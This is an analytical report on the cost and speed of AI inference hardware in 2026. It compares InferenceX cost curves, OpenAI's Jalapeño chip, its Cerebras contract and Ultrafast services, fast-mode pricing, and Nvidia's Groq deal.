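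InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, runs the same open models on different companies' machines at many settings. The table below shows its cost figures for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, each a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The Kimi figures come from SemiAnalysis's cost comparison of the two racks, and the others from its pages *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*. All the models used four-bit weights. In the first three rows, prompts had about 8,000 tokens and answers about 1,000. The last row is from AgentX, a newer test that replays real coding-agent sessions.

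| Model and machine | Slowest setting shown | Middle | Fastest setting shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 family, GB200 | $0.058 at 64 tokens/s | $0.334 at 103 | $0.705 at 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 family, GB300 | $0.064 at 64 tokens/s | $0.381 at 103 | $0.832 at 141 |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | $0.052 at 95 tokens/s | $0.135 at 167 | $0.667 at 240 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300, coding agents | $0.009 at 70 tokens/s | $0.028 at 111 | $0.179 at 151 |

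These costs are per million tokens, counting both the prompt and the answer. SemiAnalysis estimates what a large cloud company would pay to own and run the hardware, using July 2026 prices of $1.86 an hour for each GB200 GPU and $2.31 for each GB300. Customers pay much more. The coding-agent costs are so low because most of each request is earlier text that the machine has already processed and stored.

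Across the four rows, making the output 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast multiplies the cost by 12 to 20. The cost rises more slowly at first. With DeepSeek R1, going from 95 to 167 tokens per second multiplies it by 2.6, and going from 167 to 240 multiplies it by almost five. Much of the increase comes from serving fewer users at once. On Kimi, the GB200 system handled about 1,200 simultaneous requests at the slowest setting and 27 at the fastest. In the coding-agent test, the GB300 system dropped from about 530 to one.

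The big racks also lose their cost advantage at high speed. On the coding-agent test, the GB300 rack costs a quarter as much per token as an ordinary server with B300 GPUs at 70 tokens per second, but about 50% more at 151. SemiAnalysis warns that it counts chips differently when prefill and decode run on separate GPUs, so comparisons between machines are less exact than comparisons of one machine at different speeds.

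SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000-token prompts, at 200 tokens per second per user, at $2.10 per million tokens on the GB300 and $5.92 on the GB200. On real coding sessions with the same model, the B200, B300 and GB300 could not reach that speed.

Codex ran at roughly 61 to 65 tokens per second on GPUs, which is near the cheap end of the curve for these open models. OpenAI could probably have doubled that speed on the same hardware by accepting a much higher cost per token. It could not have reached, in this way, the 750 tokens per second that is the top speed of its Ultrafast tier on Cerebras. So "too slow" could have meant that moderately higher speeds were too expensive and very high speeds were out of reach. The curve for OpenAI's own models may have a different shape, and the company has not published it.

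The praise for Nvidia's value also has good support. In InferenceX results from February 2026, the month of the Reuters article, SemiAnalysis found that the GB200 delivered up to 55 times the performance of Nvidia's older H100 GPU at 75 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' later *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* put the GB300's cost per token at roughly an eighth to a ninth of that of AMD's MI355X. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), describes buying chips much as these results suggest. She writes that different chips "lead on different dimensions" and that OpenAI pays for premium systems where capability matters most and looks for efficiency where scale and cost matter more.

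### Faster answers from the same GPUs

The curve measures hardware and software together, and software can move it a long way without a change of chip. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, which tracks changes over one to two months, shows the GB200's cost on one Qwen model falling by 81% after mid-September 2026. A cost or speed limit from July may therefore be out of date by December.

TileRT, a program for running models on Nvidia GPUs, optimizes only for speed. It compiles the whole decode process into a single kernel that stays running, which removes the launch delays between kernels. On GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, it generated 340 tokens per second for one user on eight B200s with 8,000-token prompts. The previous best in SemiAnalysis' data was 181, on a GB300 rack.

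TileRT got that speed by serving one request at a time. Each GPU processed about 160 tokens per second, including prompt tokens, compared with 240 per GPU for a GB300 setup that gave 12 users 154 tokens per second each. TileRT also supports very few models, because engineers have to compile each new design separately. Still, Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai sell fast services that run on it. They built those services with GPUs they already had and, unlike buyers of Cerebras or Groq machines, can return the hardware to ordinary work when demand falls.

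This weakens the case that OpenAI had to leave GPUs to get faster answers, at least for speeds of a few hundred tokens per second, but doesn't eliminate it. SemiAnalysis notes that Cerebras runs a dense 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server could, however good its software, because the GPUs would still have to read the weights from HBM.

### What a fast token costs on Cerebras and Groq machines

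SemiAnalysis's list of hourly chip costs covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI hardware but not Cerebras or Groq. Without a cost and a measured throughput at each speed, outsiders can't place Cerebras and Groq machines on the same curve as the rest. Nvidia reports 3,431 tokens per second for its Groq-based rack, but that figure comes without a cost.

List prices are a poor substitute, but they are available for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. GMI Cloud, which competes with Cerebras and Groq, lists Cerebras at about 3,000 tokens per second for $0.35 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens. It lists Groq's own cloud service at about 476 tokens per second for $0.15 and $0.60. With eight input tokens for every output token, the average price per million tokens is $0.39 at Cerebras and $0.20 at Groq. SemiAnalysis estimates that the hardware cost of running the same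 model on Nvidia's GB200 at 243 tokens per second is about $0.03 per million tokens.

On these numbers, Cerebras charges about 13 times the GB200's hardware cost for 12 times the speed. But that price also has to cover staff, idle machines and profit, and a young company may sell below cost to win customers. The comparison suggests that very fast tokens from a mid-sized model needn't be prohibitively expensive. We can't infer much from it about the largest models, which need dozens of wafers.

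### OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI also designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, which it announced with the chipmaker Broadcom on 24 June 2026. The company aims to combine the throughput of leading AI chips with "latency closer to the fastest specialized inference systems" (OpenAI, 2026). According to Shan and colleagues, design work began in mid-2024, so OpenAI was working on alternatives to Nvidia before the search that Reuters described.

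OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) followed on 25 August. OpenAI ran three open models on InferenceX, again with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and compared the results with Nvidia's. The table lists Jalapeño's figure first in each pair.

| Model and rival | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Shortest time for a whole answer | Fastest output for one user |
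|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, against GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 (1.9 times) | 1.03 s and 1.80 s (1.7 times) | 1,459 and 535 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek R1, against GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 (1.7 times) | 1.65 s and 5.99 s (3.6 times) | 700 and 169 tokens/s |
| Kimi K2.5, against GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 (1.5 times) | 1.56 s and 5.31 s (3.4 times) | 694 and 182 tokens/s |

OpenAI divided throughput, including prompt tokens, by each chip's rated power (700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300), which favours the smaller chip. The GB300 still does more work per package, by 20% to 25% according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*. At peak throughput, the two are fairly close per dollar. SemiAnalysis estimates that Jalapeño costs $1.47 an hour and the GB300 $2.31, which would give Jalapeño about 1.2 times as many tokens per dollar on Kimi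 and 1.3 times as many on DeepSeek R1.

The difference is much larger at high speed. OpenAI reports that at 169 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño still produces 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt, or 62% of its peak. The GB300 produces 118, or 1% of its peak, because 169 is its top speed in this comparison and at that speed it serves almost no other users. OpenAI presents this as a 104-fold advantage.

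That number is a misleading guide to real services because OpenAI's comparison leaves out speculative decoding. SemiAnalysis's GB300 results for DeepSeek R1, which probably include it, reach 240 tokens per second. They also show a cost of $0.135 at 167 tokens per second, which implies about 3,400 tokens per second per kilowatt. That would cut Jalapeño's lead from 104 times to between three and four times, though Jalapeño would presumably gain from speculative decoding too. Its lead looks more robust on Kimi, where Shan and colleagues report more than nine times the next best chip's result at 100 tokens per second.

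Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models scored as well on a maths test on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and it had not run AgentX, the test closest to what Codex does. Shan and colleagues also think Blackwell is the wrong comparison, since Jalapeño uses HBM4, the same new generation of memory as Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip programme, said the GB300 was the leading option on the benchmark at the time, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims its New Chips Can Outperform Nvidia Processors in Tests* (2026).

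SemiAnalysis compared OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, with early results from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest rack. It found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, but Rubin produced about as many per dollar, even with Nvidia's profit margin included. The Rubin results used speculative decoding and Jalapeño's did not. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño to pull ahead on cost once it also uses speculative decoding.

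### Does low latency need SRAM?

Jalapeño keeps the model's weights in HBM, as a GPU does. Each chip has 216 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, just under twice that of a GB300 GPU. But its top output speed on DeepSeek R1 was about four times the GB300's. If the two tests used similar numbers of chips, memory bandwidth explains roughly a doubling of speed, and other factors must explain the second doubling.

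Much of it probably comes from shorter fixed delays. The chip has 64 slices of processor cores, each beside its own slice of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. A core can fetch its share of the weights without going through the long chain of shared caches and connections that a GPU uses, and a separate network on the chip combines the cores' results. OpenAI also runs the model as one large kernel that loops on the chip, which avoids repeated launches, as TileRT does.

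DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, or 18.5 gigabytes at four bits each. By a rough calculation, eight Jalapeño chips could read that from HBM about 6,600 times per second. The measured speed of 700 tokens per second is around a tenth of this limit, so most of the time is spent on something other than reading weights. Replacing HBM with SRAM would not by itself shorten that time.

If the results hold up outside the laboratory, a chip can therefore reach about 700 tokens per second on a large model without an SRAM-heavy design. That is close to Ultrafast's speed on Cerebras, although GPT-5.6 Sol is probably larger than Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's engineers also showed Shan and colleagues a version of Codex-Spark generating a token every 1.2 milliseconds on Jalapeño, or about 830 per second. HBM's greater capacity is a big practical advantage, because a trillion parameters at four bits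 each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on three Jalapeño chips but would fill 12 Cerebras wafers.

SRAM-based chips still seem to reach the highest speeds. Cerebras lists 3,000 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120B, twice Jalapeño's best. OpenAI promises "ultra-fast-mode inference at efficiencies previously available only in fast mode", which is a claim about cost rather than a higher top speed.

Jalapeño could not have helped with the problem that Reuters described, and it had had little effect by the end of 2026. In August OpenAI planned to start deployment by the end of the year and said it would keep using Nvidia's chips widely. Shan and colleagues expected production to build up gradually over 2027, with most of the output late in the year. *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (Roach, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was keeping the chip for itself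 for now. In early December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was discussing about 300 megawatts of the chips for a data centre belonging to SB Energy, which SoftBank controls. According to *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (Faisal, 2026), the site is near Austin, Texas, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

### What customers pay for speed

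AI companies now sell the same model at different speeds, so their prices give some idea of what speed is worth. Anthropic's fast mode raises output speed up to 2.5 times without changing the model. It does little to shorten the wait before the first token, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation.

When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, output cost $150 per million tokens, six times the standard $25, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported. For Opus 4.8, the fast price was $50 and the standard price was still $25, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. By November 2026, Anthropic charged $40 for fast output from Opus 5.5 and $80 from Fable 5.2, its strongest general model. It recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of code changes, and standard speed for long tasks that run unattended.

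OpenAI has a similar tier, Fast mode, which it called priority processing until 30 July 2026. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $10 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, for up to 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time. A separate tier, Ultrafast, runs at up to 14 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). The company published no price for it and gave access only to a selected group of customers.

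Standard speed works out to about 54 tokens per second (750 divided by 14), and 2.5 times that is about 134. The InferenceX curves for large open models on GPUs cover both of these speeds but stop well short of 750. An operator could offer both standard and fast modes from one pool of GPUs by changing the batch size, though neither company says it does this.

Doubling the price could cover a steep rise in hardware costs, because hardware is probably only a small part of the standard price. The InferenceX costs rise at least 12-fold for a similar gain in speed. If the whole cost of a request is assigned to its output tokens, Kimi on a GB200 costs about $0.52 per million output tokens at 64 tokens per second and $6.35 at 141. That increase of about $6 is far less than the extra $25 that Anthropic charged on Opus 4.8. Opus may be much more expensive to run than Kimi, however, so the comparison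 doesn't show whether the doubled price covered Anthropic's own costs.

For a customer, the premium can be modest. The earlier example task, with 20,000 output tokens, would finish four minutes sooner at 2.5 times its original 50 tokens per second, and its output would cost an extra 50 cents at the Opus 4.8 prices. The charge for input also doubles, which can add more than the output does in a long coding session. The total would still be cheap if a well-paid developer were waiting for the result, but the extra money would be wasted if the agent was running overnight.

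*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) takes these tiers as proof that users will pay more for speed. Anthropic has kept extending fast mode to new models, which suggests that some customers buy it. But neither company publishes how many customers pay, and the drop from six times the standard price to twice may mean that few did at first, or that fast output became cheaper to provide.

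### Did Google's chips make Claude and Gemini faster?

Reuters wrote that Claude and Gemini benefited from relying more on Google's TPUs. Published speeds don't show this benefit for Claude. Build Fast with AI, a site for developers, puts Claude Opus 4.7 at about 61 tokens per second on Anthropic's service and calls this below average for its price. Codex had the same median decode speed in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected. Claude Code's lead in those logs was on a measure that included the wait before the first token.

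Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Nvidia, so Claude's speed is a poor test of how fast TPUs are. Anthropic sells fast mode directly and through Google Cloud, but not through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The reason might be where the fast hardware is or the terms of Anthropic's contracts.

Gemini has a better claim to speed. GMI Cloud lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at about 278 tokens per second and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini at 100 to 150. Both are lighter than their makers' flagship models, but neither company publishes their size. A model with fewer active parameters runs faster on any chip, so the gap could come from size rather than hardware. The same list says Gemini can take up to 15 seconds to produce its first token at its highest reasoning setting. With that delay, a 1,000-token answer would take almost 19 seconds, including less than four seconds to generate the output.

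A fair test would run one model on both kinds of chip at the same cost. SemiAnalysis promised in August 2026 to add Google's TPUv7 to InferenceX. It puts the TPU's cost at $1.03 an hour, less than half that of a GB300 GPU. If a TPU does more than half as much work at a given speed, Google could use smaller batches, and so answer faster, for the same money. That advantage would come from price rather than memory design, since TPUs also use HBM.

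## What did OpenAI buy from Cerebras, and how fast are its models now?

OpenAI bought 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, in a contract that Cerebras now values at more than $20 billion. OpenAI's two fastest services run on Cerebras hardware, one at over 1,000 tokens per second and the other at up to 750. Few customers have had access to them. In October 2026, OpenAI opened two more "Ultrafast" services to a much wider group, and at least one of them runs on Nvidia GPUs.

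### The contract

OpenAI agreed to the purchase in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on Cerebras's share offering documents, and the two companies announced it on 14 January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the value at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the deal. In its first-quarter results in June, Cerebras (2026) put it at more than $20 billion. The capacity was still 750 megawatts, so a bigger order doesn't explain the increase. Bloomberg's sources may have given a cautious minimum, or the companies may have changed the terms. The June figure is about $27 million per megawatt.

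Bloomberg reported that Cerebras would host the machines and OpenAI would pay to use them. Cerebras therefore has to find buildings with enough power and cooling.

Claw Times, a small news site, reports further terms from the offering documents and CNBC's coverage of them. Cerebras is to deliver 250 megawatts a year from 2026 to 2028. OpenAI can buy another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. Cerebras also gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) for up to 33.4 million non-voting shares. OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys enough computing.

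The warrants work like a discount that Cerebras pays in shares. Accounting rules treat them much the same way, so Cerebras gradually subtracts their value from its revenue. Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026), its filing for the second quarter, shows that it subtracted $44 million for all customers with warrants from core revenue of $210 million. The real cost of the contract to OpenAI is lower than the headline figure, and could be much lower if Cerebras's share price rises. The warrants also give OpenAI a financial interest in Cerebras's success, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's praise for its hardware.

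In January, OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, of which Cerebras still owed $918 million at the end of June. Under the plan that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025, by contrast, Nvidia would have invested in OpenAI, its customer. OpenAI probably had little choice but to lend the money if it wanted the machines soon, because Cerebras had only $510 million in revenue in 2025 and had to pay for data centres before it could earn anything from them.

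Reuters' unnamed sources said Nvidia had approached Cerebras about buying the company, but Cerebras turned Nvidia down and made its deal with OpenAI instead. If Cerebras had accepted, OpenAI would have had to buy Cerebras wafers from Nvidia.

### Codex-Spark

The first product of the deal was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that OpenAI released on 12 February and that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second. That is roughly 15 times the speed of its predecessor, according to Edwards (2026) in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. This fits the 65 or so tokens per second that Codex reached on GPUs. But Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and a smaller model runs faster on any chip, so the hardware accounts for only part of the gain.

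OpenAI called the release a research preview and limited it to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and a few companies, which could build the model into their own products. Users had a separate usage allowance and might have to queue when demand was high. The model handled only text, with up to 128,000 tokens of context. Coding agents often exceed that, so Codex-Spark would have suited short sessions better than long ones.

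It was also less capable than the full model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026) calls it "less powerful but speedier". OpenAI reported "strong performance" on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, two tests of how well agents do software work, and said the model finished the tasks in a fraction of the time. That wording doesn't show how many more tasks the full model solved.

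The programmer Simon Willison tried one of his usual informal tests, asking a model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. He wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was "significantly slower, but the pelican is a lot better". One drawing is weak evidence of how well a model programs, and Willison was more interested in the speed, which he expected to help people stay absorbed in their work.

A fast, weaker model can make up for some of its mistakes by trying again. At 15 times the speed, several attempts may take less time than one attempt by the larger model. But someone has to notice that an attempt has failed, and Codex-Spark doesn't run tests unless the user asks.

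### GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second

OpenAI removed most of that compromise on 13 August, when it began offering a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, on Cerebras hardware. The preview ran at up to 750 tokens per second, or 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI had announced the plan on 26 June, in its post introducing the GPT-5.6 models.

This comparison is fairer to both kinds of hardware than the one for Codex-Spark because Cerebras runs the same model as the standard service, split across many wafers. It still exaggerates the difference between the chips, because OpenAI presumably puts many users in each batch on the standard service to save money. OpenAI's Fast mode reaches about 134 tokens per second. If Fast mode runs on GPUs, as seems likely, Cerebras was five to six times as fast as the fastest GPU service that OpenAI then sold for the same model.

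Whole tasks sped up by less than 14 times. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that in Cerebras's own tests on GDPval, a set of office and professional tasks, Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as standard with no loss of quality. That would fit if steps other than generating tokens had taken about 12% of the original time. Er also reports that Ultrafast took about 11 hours to answer the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 78 hours, with comparable accuracy. This is weaker evidence about the hardware, because the two models differ and Cerebras ran them in different coding tools.

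OpenAI first offered the service to selected customers through its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, says capacity is limited and that OpenAI will choose customers based on availability and how well their work fits. OpenAI asks applicants about their expected usage and where delays cause them the most trouble.

Most of the uses OpenAI describes involve someone waiting for a result. Its engineers use Ultrafast during outages, when they have to read logs and find the cause while the system is still failing. Its researchers, who used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, can now fit several rounds into a working day. The trading firm Jane Street was an early customer, and John Crepezzi, who works on AI assistants there, praised the speed. OpenAI published no figures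 on how much more work any of these people finished.

Some observers wondered if OpenAI had weakened its main model to fit it on the wafers. The newsletter mtslive guesses in *The Sol Also Rises* that OpenAI designed GPT-5.6 around the limits of Cerebras's chips, and that this helps explain why Anthropic seemed to have pulled ahead in raw intelligence. The main evidence is that OpenAI reportedly finished training the underlying model in March, two months after announcing the Cerebras deal.

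OpenAI had a reason to take the wafers into account after committing billions of dollars to them. But mtslive also presumes that GPT-5.6 has the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI didn't offer on Cerebras. If so, OpenAI may have just needed a few more months to get a large model running there. Cerebras can also fit a bigger model by adding wafers, so cost limits model size more than any fixed maximum does.

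### Ultrafast on Nvidia's GPUs

On 1 October, OpenAI released an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol. This mode runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. It is up to eight times as fast as standard Astra, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

Blackwell was Nvidia's newest generation in use when Reuters published its article in February, so OpenAI got an eightfold gain from a kind of chip it already had. Nvidia doesn't break down where the gain came from. Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer for computing, told Nvidia that OpenAI had used its internal models to optimise inference on the GPUs. Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, said that Astra can write kernels that make Nvidia's hardware "compelling across the full frontier of latency, throughput and cost".

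In February, by contrast, seven people told Reuters that Nvidia's hardware was too slow for some of OpenAI's work. The quotes come from Nvidia's marketing, and a company that depends on Nvidia's chips would be unlikely to complain about them on Nvidia's blog. But the product exists, and OpenAI chose GPUs for the fast version of its flagship model. Cerebras had written in its *Prospectus Summary* that OpenAI "selected us to be its fast inference solution", but by October OpenAI had at least one other.

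The staff may still have been right in January, when they didn't yet have Astra to write kernels for them. OpenAI may also be accepting a very high cost per token to reach these speeds. Harris doesn't give the speed in tokens per second, the number of users each machine serves or the cost of serving them.

About a week later, OpenAI released an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it describes as close to Astra in performance. According to *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's October developer update by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the mode runs at up to 300 tokens per second in Codex. It is up to eight times the standard speed in Codex and up to six times in the API.

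This service is open to far more people than the August preview was. Customers can buy it through the API at six times the standard price, according to the technology site IT之家's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026). Subscribers to the Pro 500 plan and some companies and educational institutions can use it in Codex.

Neither report names the hardware behind GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast, but it is probably Nvidia's GPUs. The gain in Codex is the same as for Astra, which OpenAI had put on Blackwell a week earlier. The speed is well under half that of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras, and close to the 340 tokens per second that TileRT reached running a large open model on eight B200s. OpenAI also launched the service in every region it supports, which would be hard to do with scarce Cerebras machines, and it had credited Cerebras prominently in February and August. Still, OpenAI could be using a mix of chips,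 or running Cerebras machines in a way that trades some speed for capacity.

| Service | Release in 2026 | Hardware | Top speed | Compared with standard | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 12 February | Cerebras | Over 1,000 tokens/s | No standard version | Pro subscribers and a few API partners |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 13 August | Cerebras | 750 tokens/s | 14 times | Selected API customers |
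| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 1 October | Nvidia Blackwell | Not published | 8 times | API customers and some subscribers |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | October | Probably Nvidia GPUs | 300 tokens/s in Codex | 8 times in Codex, 6 in the API | API customers and some subscribers |

It isn't clear whether the GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI released in mid-November, have a fast tier. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide may have been out of date in late November, since it didn't mention GPT-6.2 and still described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's most intelligent model.

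### What everyone else gets

Most people use none of these services. The standard speed for subscribers rose from about 30 to about 50 tokens per second in October 2026. A speed of 300 tokens per second is about ten times the old standard and six times the new one. Taken literally, the "eight times" that OpenAI advertises implies a standard speed of about 38 tokens per second, which is between the two.

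Even 50 tokens per second is a little slower than the 61 to 65 that Codex reached on GPUs around the time of the complaint. These figures come from different models and ways of measuring, so the small difference may not mean much. But there is no sign that output became much faster for ordinary subscribers during the year, and OpenAI sold the faster speed as a separate product.

Subscribers may still have waited less for finished work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got better results than earlier models in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. If an older model needed 20,000 tokens for a task at 65 tokens per second, it would have spent a little over five minutes generating them. A newer one that needed 12,000 tokens would take four minutes at 50 tokens per second. (The token counts are invented.)

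Going from the standard 50 tokens per second to 300 saves more time than going from 300 to 750. Writing 20,000 tokens takes 400 seconds at 50 tokens per second, 67 seconds at 300 and 27 seconds at 750, so the first step saves 333 seconds and the second saves 40. If GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast does run on GPUs, Nvidia's hardware can already give a coding agent about nine-tenths of the time saving it would get from Cerebras at 750. The remaining 40 seconds matter most in live conversation, during an outage, or when a developer is making many small edits.

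### Why so few people can use the Cerebras services

When OpenAI released Codex-Spark in February, it said it was still working with Cerebras to increase data-centre capacity. In August it promised to widen access to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast "as capacity grows". Cerebras, which supplies OpenAI through its cloud services, said in November that data-centre capacity was limiting its revenue from those services.

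The shortage seems to be of powered buildings more than of chips. Cerebras said in its August filing that it had secured its supply of wafers from their manufacturer, TSMC, and that its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold in 2026. Its machines also don't need HBM or some other components that are scarce across the industry. By then Cerebras had raised $6.4 billion in its share offering and held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, but data centres still take time to build and connect to the grid.

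By August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. If the schedule that Claw Times reported still holds, OpenAI should have 500 megawatts by the end of 2027. That would leave only a little over 100 megawatts for Cerebras's other customers, including the coding companies Cognition and Lovable, which signed up in the second quarter. Cerebras would also need to find more sites to complete OpenAI's 750 megawatts in 2028.

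Cerebras's accounts suggest that only a small part of OpenAI's capacity was running in mid-2026. If OpenAI paid $20 billion evenly over three years, it would pay about $1.7 billion per quarter. Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services, for all its customers, was $126 million in the second quarter. OpenAI's payments may continue beyond 2028, which would lower the quarterly average, but not by enough to account for the thirteenfold difference.

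Cerebras had a backlog of $26 billion in undelivered orders at the end of September, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*. The company expected core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for 2026, and at that rate it would take about 29 years to clear the backlog. It plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027, but clearing the backlog would still take many years at that higher rate. Third-quarter core revenue was $231 million, 10% more than in the second quarter, which is slow growth for a company with so many orders waiting.

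Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told analysts that a significant portion of the backlog came from OpenAI. OpenAI's contract is worth more than $20 billion and probably makes up most of the backlog. Wheatley infers from this that other customers have shorter waits. That is more likely for companies that buy machines for their own data centres, since companies that rent machines need the same kind of hosted space as OpenAI. Feldman saw the opportunity mainly in hardware sales, where long waits for GPUs could send buyers to Cerebras.

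Even the full 750 megawatts wouldn't be enough to give every Codex user this speed. If OpenAI's models needed as much hardware as Xie, Shan and Chu estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro with very long contexts, 750 megawatts could handle roughly 190,000 requests at once. Codex alone had more than 5 million weekly users in June, and some of them run several agents at a time. The estimate is only a rough guide, because shorter contexts would raise that number and larger models would lower it.

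Cerebras could serve more people with the same wafers if other chips handled prefill. It says its combined system with AMD raises throughput by up to five times, and it planned to put it into production in the last quarter of 2026. A similar system with Amazon is due in early 2027. When OpenAI released Codex-Spark, it wrote that GPUs and Cerebras machines could share a single job for the best performance, but it hasn't said whether its own services combine them this way.

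## What became of the Groq talks, and could Nvidia's Groq-based machines supply the 10%?

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chip designers in December 2025. One of Reuters' sources said the deal ended OpenAI's talks with Groq. Nvidia now sells machines built on that technology. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI would be one of the largest buyers, but by early December there was no public sign that it had received any. These machines could supply the 10% of inference computing mentioned elsewhere in the Reuters article, but so could Cerebras, and the source didn't tie the figure to either company.

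### How Nvidia got Groq's chip team

OpenAI had wanted Groq to provide it with computing power, according to Reuters. Investors were also interested in funding Groq at a valuation of about $14 billion. But on 24 December 2025 Groq announced its licensing deal with Nvidia.

Most news reports put the price at $20 billion. That figure comes from CNBC, whose main source was Groq investor Alex Davis, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025). Nvidia's own filings put the total at $17 billion. The annual filing lists $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). In its August quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) reported that it had paid $2.9 billion more and still owed $986 million. The $3 billion difference between CNBC's figure and Nvidia's total may be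 pay and shares for the staff who moved, which accounting rules often keep separate from a purchase price.

Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion, or about 85%, as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to particular assets. Goodwill includes the value of an experienced team and whatever the buyer expects to gain from combining the businesses. The accounts don't separate the two, but they suggest that Nvidia was paying for far more than permission to use some designs.

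### Why a non-exclusive licence could end the talks

Nvidia's licence wasn't exclusive, so OpenAI could in principle have bought one too. But OpenAI was trying to get working machines, and a licence doesn't include them. Someone still has to design the next chip, have it manufactured and write its software. Groq's software is unusually hard to replace because its compiler has to schedule every step of a model's work in advance. Many of the people who knew how to do all this now worked for Nvidia, and Reuters wrote that Groq was turning to cloud-based software instead.

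OpenAI's own chip team might have made use of a licence, but it had been working on Jalapeño since 2024 and had chosen HBM for that chip. A second design based on a different principle would have taken years, and OpenAI wanted faster answers soon.

Groq's cloud service also stayed open, so OpenAI could still have rented some machines. But the deal probably ended the chance of a large contract with deliveries over several years, like the one OpenAI signed with Cerebras. A buyer signing such a contract needs to believe that the supplier will still be improving its chips in year three.

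Only one source said that Nvidia's deal with Groq ended OpenAI's talks, and the talks may have been failing for other reasons. OpenAI agreed to its Cerebras purchase in the same month, and those 750 megawatts may have been all the fast hardware it wanted.

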